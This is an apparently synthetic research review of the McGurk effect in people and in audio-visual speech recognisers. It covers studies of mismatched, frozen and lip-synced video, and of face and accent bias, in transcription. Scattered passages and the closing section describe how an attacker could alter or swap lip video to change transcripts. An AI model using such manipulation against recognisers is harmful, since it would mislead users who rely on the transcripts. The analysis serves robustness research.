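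McGurk and MacDonald found the effect in 98% of adults, while later studies found it in between 17% and 81%. Magnotti, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation*, traced part of the gap to the clips. The original clips repeated a double syllable ("ba-ba, ba-ba, ba-ba"), whereas most later ones used a single "ba". Among 76 people, the repeated double syllables produced the effect on 68% of trials and the single syllable on 48%. Repeating separate "ba"s made no difference, so the cause seems to be co-articulation, the way neighbouring syllables run into each other. Ordinary sentences are co-articulated too, so tests on single syllables may understate the effect in running speech.

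How often people experience the McGurk effect varies widely with both the person and the clip. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English* (2025), Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues tested 307 people in China and the United States on nine clips. The two national averages were close, at 48% and 44%, but some individuals never experienced the effect and others always did. The weakest clip produced it on 14% of trials and the strongest on 83%. A model's fusion rate is therefore hard to interpret without results from people who watched the same clips.

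### One talker or two

Listeners don't blend the reverse pairing, though they would if they simply combined what they hear with what they see. Magnotti and Beauchamp explain this by causal inference. In their account, a listener also estimates whether the voice and the face share a source, and relies less on the face when a shared source seems unlikely.

Their model places each syllable on a map, with auditory features on one axis and visual features on the other. "Da" lies between "ba" and "ga" on both. The sound gives a position $X_A$ and the video a position $X_V$, each with random error, and the matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_V$ describe the size of the errors along each axis. If one talker produced both, the best estimate is an average weighted by reliability:

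$$X_{AV} = \Sigma_{AV}\left(\Sigma_A^{-1}X_A + \Sigma_V^{-1}X_V\right), \qquad \Sigma_{AV} = \left(\Sigma_A^{-1}+\Sigma_V^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

The more precise a source is along an axis, the closer the estimate is to that source on that axis. The estimate is therefore closer to the sound's position on the auditory axis and to the video's position on the visual axis.

If there were two talkers, the face gives no information about the voice, and the listener should use $X_A$ alone. The model starts from even odds of one talker or two, and calculates how much better one talker explains the two positions:

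$$d = \log\frac{P(X_A, X_V \mid \text{one talker})}{P(X_A, X_V \mid \text{two talkers})}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a single talker. The final position mixes the two possibilities in that proportion:

$$X = p\,X_{AV} + (1-p)\,X_A$$

Without the causal inference step, the model predicted "da" on more than 99% of trials for both pairings. With it, the model predicted 49% "da" for the McGurk pairing, where people gave 40%, and 97% "ga" for the reverse pairing, where people gave 96%. Over six conflicting pairings, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.21 without causal inference. Magnotti and Beauchamp set the parameters by hand rather than fitting them to the answers, which makes the match more impressive. But the experiment used one talker and offered only three answers, so it is a narrow test of how people hear speech.

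Because the model averages, a face keeps some influence even when the listener thinks it probably belongs to someone else. At $p = 0.4$, two talkers are more likely than one, but the blended estimate still gets 40% of the weight. This may be why people fuse syllables even when a man's voice accompanies a woman's face. In *The unity hypothesis revisited*, participants fused the syllables in such clips on 34% of trials, and on 27% after learning that the face and voice did not belong together. People also fuse less often as the delay between lips and voice grows, so an attacker who keeps false lips in time with the voice preserves one of the strongest signs of a shared source.

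None of the four recognisers described earlier has a separate step for estimating $p$, although training could have produced something that works like one. A separate mismatch detector could also estimate $p$.

### A worked example of weighted evidence

A simpler calculation shows how "da" can win when neither source ranks it first. Suppose a recogniser gives each syllable $s$ a probability from the sound and another from the video, and combines them with a weight $L$ between 0 and 1 on the sound:

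$$\text{score}(s) = L\log p_{\text{sound}}(s) + (1-L)\log p_{\text{video}}(s)$$

The probabilities below are invented. The voice says "ba" and the lips say "ga".

| Syllable | From sound | From video | Score at L = 0.7 | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 0.90 | 0.01 | **−1.46** | −2.36 | −4.16 |
| da | 0.08 | 0.45 | −2.01 | **−1.66** | −0.97 |
| ga | 0.02 | 0.54 | −2.92 | −2.26 | **−0.95** |

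The highest score wins. "Ba" and "da" tie when the sound's preference for "ba" exactly offsets the video's preference for "da":

$$L\log\frac{0.90}{0.08} = (1-L)\log\frac{0.45}{0.01}$$

This gives $2.42L = 3.81(1-L)$, or $L \approx 0.61$. The same calculation gives a tie between "da" and "ga" at about 0.12. The answer is therefore "ba" when $L$ is above 0.61, "da" between 0.12 and 0.61, and "ga" below 0.12. Because the scores use logarithms, a near-zero probability from either source sharply lowers a syllable's score, which is why the video's 0.01 for "ba" has such a large effect.

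If noise in the sound flattens its probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 while the video stays the same, "ba" wins only when $L$ is above 0.88, and "da" wins when $L$ is between 0.31 and 0.88. A recogniser with $L$ fixed at 0.7 would change its answer from "ba" to "da" because of the noise alone. False lip movements can therefore influence the transcript more in a noisy room, even if the model never adjusts its weighting.

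The same rule can reproduce the human answer to the reverse pairing. For example, the voice might give "ga" 0.90, "da" 0.08 and "ba" 0.02, while closed lips give "ba" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. "Da" never wins, because the lips give "da" and "ga" equal probability and the voice gives "ga" more. "Ga" wins when $L$ is above about 0.55. With $L$ between 0.55 and 0.61, the rule fuses the McGurk pairing and follows the voice in the reverse one, without estimating whether the voice and lips belong together. Magnotti and Beauchamp's simpler model could not do this because the average of "ba" and "ga" on its map is "da", regardless of which syllable is heard and which is seen. So a recogniser that responds like people to both pairings isn't necessarily performing causal inference.

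### AV-HuBERT on single syllables

*A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the large version of AV-HuBERT on clips of four men and four women in which the voice said "ba" and the lips said "ga". For each clip, the model produced five candidate transcripts with a likelihood for each. The researchers rescaled the likelihoods to add up to 100% and classified each candidate by its first speech sound. They also made 100 variants of the model by adding small random changes to weights in the first six transformer layers, which matter most for combining sound and picture. They compared the results with the answers of 100 people who had watched the same clips in an earlier experiment.

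The variants gave an answer other than "b" 59% of the time, and people did so 56% of the time. These rates are close, but the mix of other answers differed. The table shows the percentage for each answer.

| First sound of the answer | AV-HuBERT, "ba" without video | AV-HuBERT, "ba" with "ga" lips | People, "ba" with "ga" lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b" | 85 | 41 | 44 |
| "d", "t" or "th" (fused) | 0.2 | 21 | 41 |
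| No consonant, as in "ah" | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| "f" | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| "g" | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |

The model got 15 per cent of its answers wrong without any video and 59 per cent wrong with the mismatched video, so the mismatch accounts for about 44 percentage points. People fused the two syllables about twice as often as the model did. The model's most common error was dropping the consonant, which people rarely did.

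The lip video probably causes the missing consonants. When AV-HuBERT received only silent video of "ga", 58% of its answers had no initial consonant. This agrees with Papadopoulos and Harte's finding that its visual features contain little information about sounds such as "g". The open lips seem to have been strong evidence against "b" but weak evidence for any particular sound. An attacker using this pairing could often remove the right consonant but would have much less control over what replaced it.

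The control clips support the view that conflict between voice and lips caused the fused answers. When the two matched, the model identified 94% of syllables correctly and people identified 97%. When the voice said "ga" and the lips said "ba", 91% of the model's answers and 96% of people's began with "g".

The 59% is a share of likelihood across five candidates, so it doesn't mean that 59% of final transcripts were wrong. The 100 variants are copies of one trained network, so they are not independent in the way 100 people are. Their spread, from 38% to 85%, depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add. The lack of a statistically significant difference from people (p = 0.3) is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

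A lone syllable is also unusual input for a model trained on sentences. Some of AV-HuBERT's odd answers may be guesses at familiar words, as when it lip-read "acupuncture" as "anthropology" in Jain and Harte's tests. In a sentence, the surrounding words could help the model identify the right consonant or make a wrong one more plausible.

### A second test, with 25 clips

*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) also tested the large AV-HuBERT, using 25 conflicting clips and 25 matching ones from native Spanish speakers. In each conflicting clip, the burst of sound in "ba" coincided with the widest opening of the lips in "ga". The model transcribed 17 of the 25 conflicting clips as "da" and the other 8 as "ba". It transcribed 24 of the 25 matching "ba" clips correctly. Forty-four people each watched one conflicting clip, and 21 reported "da", 14 "ba", 6 "ga" and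 3 "pa".

Portillo López's abstract describes the model's fusion rate of 68% as "significantly exceeding" the human rate of 47.7%. The paper describes a resampling test for this comparison but reports no result from it. A standard two-proportion test on the published counts gives

$$z = \frac{0.680 - 0.477}{\sqrt{0.551 \times 0.449 \times \left(\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{44}\right)}} \approx 1.63, \qquad p \approx 0.10$$

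which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points below the human rate to 44 points above it. The samples are also too small to support the paper's other main claim, that the model and people resist the illusion equally often because their rates of "ba" answers were 32.0% and 31.8%. The margin of error on that difference is about 23 points either way. Comparisons between groups of people have the same problem: *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect* cites simulations in which reliably detecting a 10-point difference in fusion took more than 300 participants.

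Portillo López also concludes that the model is more rigid than people, because it never gave answers such as "pa". But the analysis tracked the model's probabilities for only three answers, "ba", "da" and "ga". Ma and colleagues scored free transcripts from the same architecture and found 18 different first sounds, compared with 17 for people. The scoring may therefore explain the apparent rigidity, and some of the difference in fusion rates, since an answer like "ah" had no category of its own. In both experiments, "ga" lips often stopped AV-HuBERT from writing "ba", but the results differ on how often it wrote "da" instead.

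### Whole words, and noise in training

An earlier paper, *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (Grasse and Tata, 2024), examined how training affects the outcome, using nine recorded sets of three real words. In one set, the audio was "mail", the video showed a speaker saying "deal", and the expected fusion was "nail". The audio has a nasal consonant and the video shows an open mouth, so "n" fits both better than "m" or "d". Other sets turned "boat" into "vote", "bent" into "vent" and "met" into "net". Any of these changes could alter the meaning of a sentence while leaving it grammatical.

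Grasse and Tata compared the internal features that a network produced for a conflicting clip with its features for ordinary recordings of the three words, and counted the nearest word as the answer. This avoids training an extra classifier that might learn to fuse the streams itself, but it forces every clip into one of three categories and leaves out the decoder that a working recogniser would use to produce a transcript.

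Networks trained on noisy speech gave more fused answers, and more answers that followed the lips, than counterparts trained on clean speech. This held in every comparison, including those between versions of AV-HuBERT and of an older recogniser called Deep AVSR. AV-HuBERT's pre-training had included substituted mouth footage, while the other networks had been trained only on matching lips. Both kinds showed the effect, so exposure to some false footage was evidently neither necessary for it nor enough to prevent it.

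The networks fused less often than the 14 people who took the same test. But the human figure is hard to interpret, because the paper reports that people chose the "fused" word on 74.4% of trials when they heard the sound alone.

More noise in training doesn't always make a network rely more on the lips. To vary the noise more finely, Grasse and Tata trained a small network of their own with babble at levels from 10 dB down to −15 dB, and tested it on clean clips. Fused and lip-following answers became more common as the training noise rose, up to −5 dB. At −10 dB and −15 dB they vanished, and the network always chose the word in the voice. It still identified words with at least 95% accuracy when the lips and voice matched, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. Grasse and Tata could not explain it. One possibility is that, with so much noise, the network no longer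 had enough examples of lips and voice moving together.

### Correct, frozen and mismatched lips in sentences

*Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from running speech, though its system was built to restore damaged speech, not to transcribe it. A lip reader, the video-only version of Auto-AVSR, produces ten candidate transcripts. A language model picks one and corrects it using whatever speech is still audible. A generator then creates a new soundtrack from the text, the video and the damaged sound. To score the result, the researchers transcribe this soundtrack with Whisper.

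One set of experiments varied only the video given to the generator, keeping the sound, text and random seed the same. The video showed the correct lips, a frozen mouth made by repeating the first frame, or mismatched lips from another part of the same recording. In the mismatched footage, the same speaker said none of the target words except common ones such as "the". The lip reader had produced the text from the correct lips, so the text was often but not always right.

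The rise in the generator's errors from correct to frozen lips estimates the harm from losing the correct lip movements, and the further rise from frozen to mismatched lips estimates the added harm from wrong movements. The table gives word error rates (WERs) in per cent for 4.8-second clips in babble.

| Part of the clip in noise | Correct lips | Frozen mouth | Mismatched lips | Lost help | Added by wrong lips |
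|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words, −10 dB | 18.9 | 23.6 | 29.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Four words, −20 dB | 25.4 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Whole clip, −10 dB | 47.1 | 71.4 | 102.4 | 24.3 | 31.0 |
| Whole clip, −20 dB | 70.4 | 115.4 | 115.7 | 45.0 | 0.3 |
| All 914 samples | 40.9 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 21.2 | 10.4 |

Overall, about two thirds of the damage came from losing the correct lip movements and one third from adding the wrong ones. Generating the same sample twice with its own video changed the results by at most 0.1 points, so random variation can't explain the differences.

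The share of the harm caused by the wrong lips depends heavily on the noise level. With babble at −10 dB over the whole clip, showing the wrong lips did more harm than losing the right ones. At −20 dB, the wrong lips added almost no further harm, because the output with a frozen mouth was already unusable. Testing only in the heaviest noise would therefore have made the wrong lips seem no worse than a frozen mouth.

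Mismatched lips also reduced accuracy when there was no noise but some words were missing. The researchers silenced one to ten words in each of 1,877 clips. The generator restored the missing words exactly in 38.8% of clips with correct lips, 36.6% with a frozen mouth and 32.5% with mismatched lips. In this test, most of the loss came from the wrong movements rather than the lack of correct ones.

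However, a frozen mouth also conflicts with the voice, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Part of what the table calls lost help may instead be harm from a misleading picture. A blank-video condition would have helped separate the two. The experiments also don't cover clean, complete sound, where the voice should be much harder to override. The scores show that the right words disappeared, but not whether the words on the false lips replaced them.

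When the mismatched video went to both the lip reader and the generator, the word error rate (WER) in severe noise rose by 40.9 points, to about 82%, compared with a rise of 31.6 points when it went only to the generator.

Razlighi and colleagues also showed that a model can become vulnerable to video that doesn't help it. They built a version in which the language model received AV-HuBERT's mouth features as well as the ten written candidates. The extra features didn't improve results on any test set. Yet when the researchers replaced them with features from another clip, exact recovery on a separate validation set fell from 64.4% to 41.7%, even though the candidates still came from the correct lips. The language model had learned to depend on the features, so a developer who measured only how much they improved accuracy would have missed the risk.

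### Measured evidence, and competing voices

The final selection step in *Read My Lips* resembles the weighted-evidence example, but with measured values. The system generates several versions of the speech and estimates how strongly the sound and video support each transcript $y$:

$$e(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{sound})}{p(y \mid \text{silence})} + \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{video})}{p(y \mid \text{frozen mouth})}$$

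Whisper supplies the first term and the lip reader supplies the second. Dividing by a phrase's probability without evidence removes most of the advantage that common phrases have regardless of the evidence. The two terms have equal weight, so their relative influence depends only on how informative each source is. The system then takes a weighted vote among the transcripts, in which better-supported ones count for more.

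For clean clips, the strongest evidence from the sound averaged 80 units (natural logarithms). With babble over the whole clip, it fell to 59 at −5 dB, 23 at −10 dB and 3 at −20 dB, while the evidence from the video stayed near 70. As in the example with invented numbers, the evidence from the sound flattens, so the picture becomes decisive even though neither the picture nor the weights have changed. The formula contains no estimate of whether the face and voice belong together. Clear but false lips could presumably provide as much evidence for the wrong words as real lips do for the right ones, although the researchers measured these values only on genuine video.

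Razlighi and colleagues also tested ordinary recognisers when the lips don't match the loudest voice. They mixed in a second speaker at −5 dB, making the person on screen the quieter of the two. The table gives WERs in per cent. USR 2.0 is a recent model that can transcribe from sound, video or both.

| Recogniser | Lips only | Lips and mixed sound |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 49.4 | 93.6 |
| USR 2.0 | 47.4 | 104.3 |
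| Llama-AVSR | 58.8 | 90.4 |

All three did much worse with the sound than without it. Whisper, which received only the audio, had a WER of 104.8% on the same mixtures, and in one example it transcribed the other speaker's sentence. Judging by their error rates, the audio-visual recognisers seem to have often transcribed the louder voice too, even though the video showed whose speech to transcribe. A program designed to separate voices by face brought the WER down to 20.7% on the clips it could process, so those clips contained the information needed to transcribe the right speaker. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes the opposite bias in general audio-visual language models, which often favour the picture when it conflicts with the sound.

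AV-HuBERT did far better with a competing speaker in Shi and colleagues' test. That test was easier because it used talks instead of conversation and the two voices were equally loud, but the training may also matter. During AV-HuBERT's training, noise was added to a quarter of the clips. Some of that noise was other people's speech, so learning which voice goes with the lips would help the model. An attacker who showed lips matching the background voice would be exploiting that skill. Auto-AVSR might be harder to redirect this way because it already tends to follow the louder voice. None of these experiments tested such a swap.

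## When does an altered or unfamiliar video make transcription worse than no video?

Three studies from 2026 report that video can make a transcript worse even when the lips are meant to match the words and nobody has added optimised noise. One study paired recorded speech with synthetic talking faces, and the other two used real footage from outside the recognisers' usual training data.

### Two meanings of "no video"

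The size of the harm depends on whether "no video" means giving an audio-visual model blank frames or using a model trained on sound alone. Dai and colleagues showed with Mandarin recordings that the first can do worse than the second. Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) at Google found the same in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, using YouTube clips with babble at 0 dB. Their audio-visual model had a word error rate (WER) of 24.96% with video and 35.51% with every frame blank, while a sound-only model of the same design had a WER of 33.54%.

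Chang and colleagues call a model robust only if extra video, in training or in use, never raises its error rate. One of their own versions, trained with randomly missing frames, did not meet this standard. Its WER was 27.58% with the complete, genuine video and 26.51% when they removed one frame in eight.

Many of the 2026 comparisons test an audio-visual model against a separately trained sound-only one. They show which model a user should choose, but not how much of the difference comes from the video.

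### One recording, 500 faces

Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *You Have a Face for Radio*, tested whether a speaker's appearance affects the transcript. They took 150 English recordings from CommonVoice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, with 50 each from people who described their accents as Indian, US or UK. They also took photographs of 500 people with neutral expressions, 100 from each of five ethnic groups and half of them women. They used Wav2Lip, a lip-synchronisation program, to animate each face to match every recording, producing 75,000 videos. Each recording sounded the same with all 500 faces, so any consistent difference in the transcripts between groups of faces had to come from the picture.

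The researchers tested mWhisper-Flamingo, a multilingual version of Whisper-Flamingo that receives a greyscale crop of the mouth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google that receives the whole frame. They ran both models on sound alone and repeated the tests with babble at 5 dB and with still photographs instead of moving faces. The table gives WERs in per cent, with the study's margin of error for sound alone.

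| Model | Accent | Noise | Sound only | Lip-synced face | Still photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo | Indian | None | 21.5 ± 7.3 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | US | None | 12.9 ± 4.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | UK | None | 17.8 ± 6.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indian | None | 7.2 ± 3.1 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | None | 6.7 ± 3.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
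| Gemini 2.5 Flash | UK | None | 8.8 ± 4.1 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | Indian | 5 dB | 49.9 ± 9.6 | 58.3 | 71.0 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | US | 5 dB | 31.8 ± 8.1 | 34.8 | 40.4 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | UK | 5 dB | 48.0 ± 15.6 | 46.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indian | 5 dB | 43.1 ± 11.6 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 5 dB | 27.3 ± 8.0 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | UK | 5 dB | 34.3 ± 9.4 | 34.3 | 41.9 |

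Without added noise, lip-synced video made both models worse for all three accents. At 5 dB, it lowered Gemini's WER by nearly four points for Indian and US accents but made no difference for UK accents, although the paper's text reports an improvement in all settings. At the same level, the video lowered mWhisper-Flamingo's WER only for UK accents, by 1.5 points, and raised it by 8.4 points for Indian accents.

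These averages are less certain than the number of videos suggests. Each sound-only figure comes from 50 recordings, and in 11 of the 12 rows its margin of error is larger than the difference that lip-synced video made. The video figures have margins of about half a point or less, but each covers 25,000 clips made from the same 50 recordings, so those margins barely reflect how the result would change with other speech. A test that compared each recording's results with and without video would be more precise, but Nachesa and colleagues don't report one. Transcription was worse with lip-synced video in all six rows without added noise, which suggests that the harm is real, but the two models transcribed the same recordings, so their results are not independent evidence.

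The differences between faces are more certain because every face appeared with every recording. The largest was 4.05 points, for mWhisper-Flamingo on Indian-accented speech without added noise, where WER was about 27% with Indian men's faces and 23% with Asian American men's. Gemini's largest gap was 2.73 points, between Asian American and white men's faces with Indian-accented speech in babble. In eight of the 12 combinations of model, accent and noise, the largest gap between groups defined by both ethnicity and gender was statistically significant after a correction for the many groups compared.

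Nachesa and colleagues conclude that the bias is unrelated to the lip-sync program, because still photographs also produced gaps between groups. But with photographs, the pattern for mWhisper-Flamingo largely reversed. Indian men's faces gave the highest WER in five of six lip-synced conditions, while Indian men's or women's faces gave the lowest in four of six conditions with photographs. If the model simply had difficulty with Indian faces, it would have done worse on them with both lip-synced video and photographs. Wav2Lip may animate some faces less well than others, perhaps because of facial hair or the lighting in the photographs. The study therefore shows that changing the face changes the transcript, but not that ethnicity is the cause.

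### Lips that move on time but can't be read

Wav2Lip's output is a poor substitute for real lips when a machine is lip-reading. In *Seeing What You Said*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) used AV-HuBERT to lip-read silent clips from LRS2. The word error rate (WER) was 23.82% on the real video and 82.06% after Wav2Lip had redrawn the mouths to fit the same speech. Yet Wav2Lip's synchrony score was slightly higher than the real video's (8.40 versus 8.25). This score is a separate model's rating of how well lips and sound fit in time. The redrawn lips moved at the right moments but mostly lacked the shapes that a lip reader needs.

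Synthetic lips can be made easier to read. When Wang and colleagues trained a generator with feedback from a smaller version of AV-HuBERT, the WER fell to 23.43%. A second lip-reading model with a different design also read the new generator's lips at least as accurately as real ones, so the improvement was not limited to one model.

Some of mWhisper-Flamingo's extra errors may therefore come from badly drawn lips rather than the unfamiliar face. In babble noise, it did worse with still photographs than with moving faces for every accent, but for Indian and US accents it did best with no video.

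Gemini probably wasn't reading the lips. In babble, a still photograph, which has no lip movements, improved its transcripts of Indian and US accents about as much as a talking face did. *HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) reports that general audio-visual models usually lack a mechanism for following rapid lip movements. The reason a photograph would help is unclear. Gemini may process a video file's soundtrack differently from an audio file, since the written instructions differed only in the words "video" and "audio".

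A few extreme outputs also distort Gemini's averages. It turned an 11-word sentence about Bantu music into a monologue of more than 100 words about cryptocurrency, for a WER of roughly 1,000%. Outputs like this probably explain the 41.9% for UK accents with still photographs in babble, which has a margin of 14.2 points. In that condition, the WER was 63.4 points higher with Asian American women's faces than with Asian American men's, and ordinary misheard words would not produce such a large gap. Gemini also sometimes refused to transcribe a clip or added descriptions of fireworks and gunshots, and both count as errors.

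### Genuine video from unfamiliar sources

Unaltered video can worsen transcription more than Wav2Lip's faces do. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte (2026) ran published versions of Auto-AVSR, AV-HuBERT and Llama-AVSR on six collections of real footage: LRS2, LRS3, GRID, LombardGrid, TCD-TIMIT and RoomReader. In LombardGrid, 54 people speak GRID-style commands, some of them while hearing loud noise through headphones. The noise makes them speak louder and move their lips more (the Lombard effect), but the recording doesn't pick it up. In TCD-TIMIT, 59 volunteers and three professional lipspeakers, who are trained to speak clearly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, read sentences aloud. RoomReader contains spontaneous Zoom conversations between 118 people. The table gives WERs in per cent, first from sound alone and then with video.

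| Test set | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.95 → 1.47 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| LRS2 | 1.46 → 1.76 | 8.26 → 7.25 | 5.07 → 4.58 |
| GRID | 12.57 → 21.47 | 42.42 → 42.98 | 42.26 → 84.14 |
| LombardGrid | 14.02 → 11.73 | 34.04 → 33.64 | 36.41 → 39.20 |
| TCD-TIMIT, lipspeakers, front view | 4.14 → 7.06 | 11.08 → 11.89 | 5.54 → 10.98 |
| TCD-TIMIT, volunteers, front view | 6.59 → 10.88 | 16.83 → 18.24 | 8.47 → 15.25 |
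| RoomReader | 25.40 → 26.39 | 36.18 → 34.44 | 88.01 → 128.54 |

On the GRID dataset, adding video raised Auto-AVSR's word error rate (WER) by 8.9 points and doubled Llama-AVSR's. The sound-only error rates on GRID are high partly because of spelling. For example, AV-HuBERT wrote "be 7" for "b 7" and "sea 1" for "c 1", which sound the same as the correct text but count as errors. The same spelling problem affects transcription with and without video, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase, but Jain and Harte don't break down the extra errors.

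On LombardGrid, where the commands follow almost the same pattern as GRID's, video lowered Auto-AVSR's WER by 2.3 points. Jain and Harte attribute this to the speakers' exaggerated lip movements. But from silent video alone, Auto-AVSR's WER was only slightly lower on LombardGrid's front view (64.88%) than on GRID (66.53%). *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also reports that only half of LombardGrid shows the Lombard effect. The benchmark pools both halves, so it can't show whether video helped more with exaggerated speech. The two collections also differ in their speakers and cameras, and either difference could affect the results.

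Filming the speaker in profile made lip-reading much harder but hardly affected transcription from audio and video together. When the camera moved from the front to the side on LombardGrid, Auto-AVSR's WER rose from 64.88% to 92.50% with video alone, but only from 11.59% to 11.87% with both. Jain and Harte conclude that models fall back on sound when the view is poor. Elsewhere in the paper they conclude that models trust visual features whatever their quality. That explanation fits the GRID results better, but if it were right, the side view should have done more harm. Taken together, the GRID and profile results show that how hard the lips are to read doesn't predict whether video will make transcription worse.

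In TCD-TIMIT, adding video to the sound raised the WER of all three models, even with professional lipspeakers. Auto-AVSR's WER from silent video was 25.91% for the professionals and 45.57% for the volunteers, so clear articulation made lip-reading much easier. But adding video to the sound still raised its WER by 2.9 points for the professionals, compared with 4.3 for the volunteers. Moving the camera by 30 degrees changed each model's WER with video by less than one point. Jain and Harte attribute the harm to the very clean recordings, which left little for video to correct. However, the sound in LRS3 was even easier to transcribe, and video did almost no harm there, so unfamiliar footage must also play a part.

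Llama-AVSR's WER of 128.54% on RoomReader comes largely from words nobody said. Many turns in these conversations are a single "yeah" or "okay", which the model sometimes transcribes as a long, unrelated passage. It does this most with video alone, where its WER was 311.48%. Auto-AVSR and AV-HuBERT were both within two points of their sound-only results on the same conversations.

All the large losses in the table belong to Auto-AVSR and Llama-AVSR, while AV-HuBERT lost at most 1.4 points. *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* lists separate audio-only and audio-visual models for Auto-AVSR and Llama-AVSR, but a single AV-HuBERT model that accepts sound with or without video. If Jain and Harte used the same versions, part of the harm on GRID may come from the audio-visual models handling unfamiliar speech worse than the audio-only ones, whatever the video shows.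 They could test this by giving the audio-visual models blank frames.

### A new test set that resembles LRS3

GRID and RoomReader differ from LRS3 in vocabulary, speaking style and picture, so any of these could cause the errors. *Assessing True Generalisability* reduces these differences by selecting clips from MultiVSR, a large YouTube collection, that closely match the LRS3 test clips in length, speech rate, noise, head angle, and the speaker's age, gender and skin tone. It tests five models on each of five such selections. The WERs below, in per cent, are averages over the five selections.

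| Model | Sound only | With video | Change | One model for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 23.6 | 23.5 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Auto-AVSR | 16.4 | 14.0 | −2.4 | No |
| USR | 21.0 | 21.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 16.6 | 18.6 | +2.0 | No |
| Llama-AVSR | 15.3 | 16.5 | +1.2 | No |

According to the paper's discussion, almost all the models did better on sound alone, but the table shows this for only three of the five. USR, the predecessor of USR 2.0, lost only half a point with video, not much more than the variation between selections (0.3 points with video). Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR did clearly worse with video, but each of those comparisons is between two separate models.

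The reference transcripts may also favour sound alone. Whisper generated them, and the researchers found a WER of 2.3% in the hour they checked by hand. Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR both process sound with Whisper's encoder, so without video to change the result, they may repeat more of the mistakes in the reference and have them scored as correct. This could explain part of a loss of one or two points.

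Auto-AVSR's gain supports the idea that familiarity matters. Its training data included AVSpeech, a collection drawn from the same YouTube videos as MultiVSR, so the model may have been trained on some of these speakers. The other four models had no AVSpeech footage in their listed training data, and none of them gained more than 0.1 points from video.

### Little to gain, much to lose

Video can help only with words that the sound gets wrong, but it can spoil any word that the sound gets right. Suppose sound alone gets a share $e$ of the words wrong, and that adding video corrects a share $r$ of those and spoils a share $h$ of the rest. Leaving aside inserted words, the change in WER is

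$$\Delta = (1-e)\,h - e\,r$$

so video does harm overall when

$$h > \frac{e\,r}{1-e}$$

In clean speech with $e = 0.01$, a video stream that corrects a tenth of the errors makes the transcript worse if it spoils more than about one correct word in a thousand. In noise with $e = 0.5$, it can spoil up to one in ten before the transcript gets worse. On LRS3, perfect lip-reading could improve Auto-AVSR's transcripts by only one percentage point, but they could get worse almost without limit. On GRID, Auto-AVSR's loss corresponds to the video spoiling about a tenth of the correctly transcribed words if it corrected no errors, and more if it corrected any.

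Ordinary training does little to prevent unfamiliar video from making transcription worse. If the training footage always resembles the test footage, a model can rely on the lips without losing accuracy, even when they only repeat information in the audio. Razlighi and colleagues gave a language model extra lip features, and it relied on them without becoming more accurate. Unfamiliar footage can then produce visual features unlike any that the fusion step was trained on.

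For the same reason, video that does slight harm in good conditions can help in bad ones. Huang and colleagues sent LRS3 test clips through Zoom and transcribed the results. Before transmission, mWhisper-Flamingo's WER was 0.68% on sound alone and 0.73% with video. Afterward, it was 10.38% on sound alone and 9.22% with video. Video also lowered the WER by about one point after transmission through Lark and Tencent Meeting. The calls damaged the picture too, and Auto-AVSR's WER for lip-reading rose from 19.08% to 90.26% over Zoom, but the sound was bad enough that the remaining visual information still helped mWhisper-Flamingo. Using recordings of real conversations, Kwak, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found in *LRS-VoxMM* that video contributes more as the sound gets worse.

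Video doesn't always help, even when the sound is noisy. In babble, adding Wav2Lip's faces raised mWhisper-Flamingo's WER for two of three accents, even though the model made many errors from sound alone. Razlighi and colleagues tested models on 44 short clips with side views, hidden mouths or animated characters, and added five kinds of noise to each. Whisper, using only the sound, had a WER of 54.1%, while the audio-visual models Auto-AVSR, Llama-AVSR and USR 2.0 had 72.5%, 60.3% and 56.3%. These figures suggest that unreadable lips did harm, but they don't prove it, because they come from different models, and the three audio-visual models or their preprocessing could not handle every clip.

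*Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tested general audio-visual models on group conversations and found that video didn't consistently improve their transcripts. Video helped the models detect when someone was speaking but slightly increased confusion about who it was.

### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who controls only the picture could exploit these weaknesses without access to the model's weights. Replacing the speaker's face with a Wav2Lip animation takes only a photograph and the original sound, and the resulting video would still score well on synchrony. The damage would probably be modest, since lip-synced faces made mWhisper-Flamingo's transcription worse by at most 8.4 points on average compared with sound alone. The choice of face group changed the result by about four points at most.

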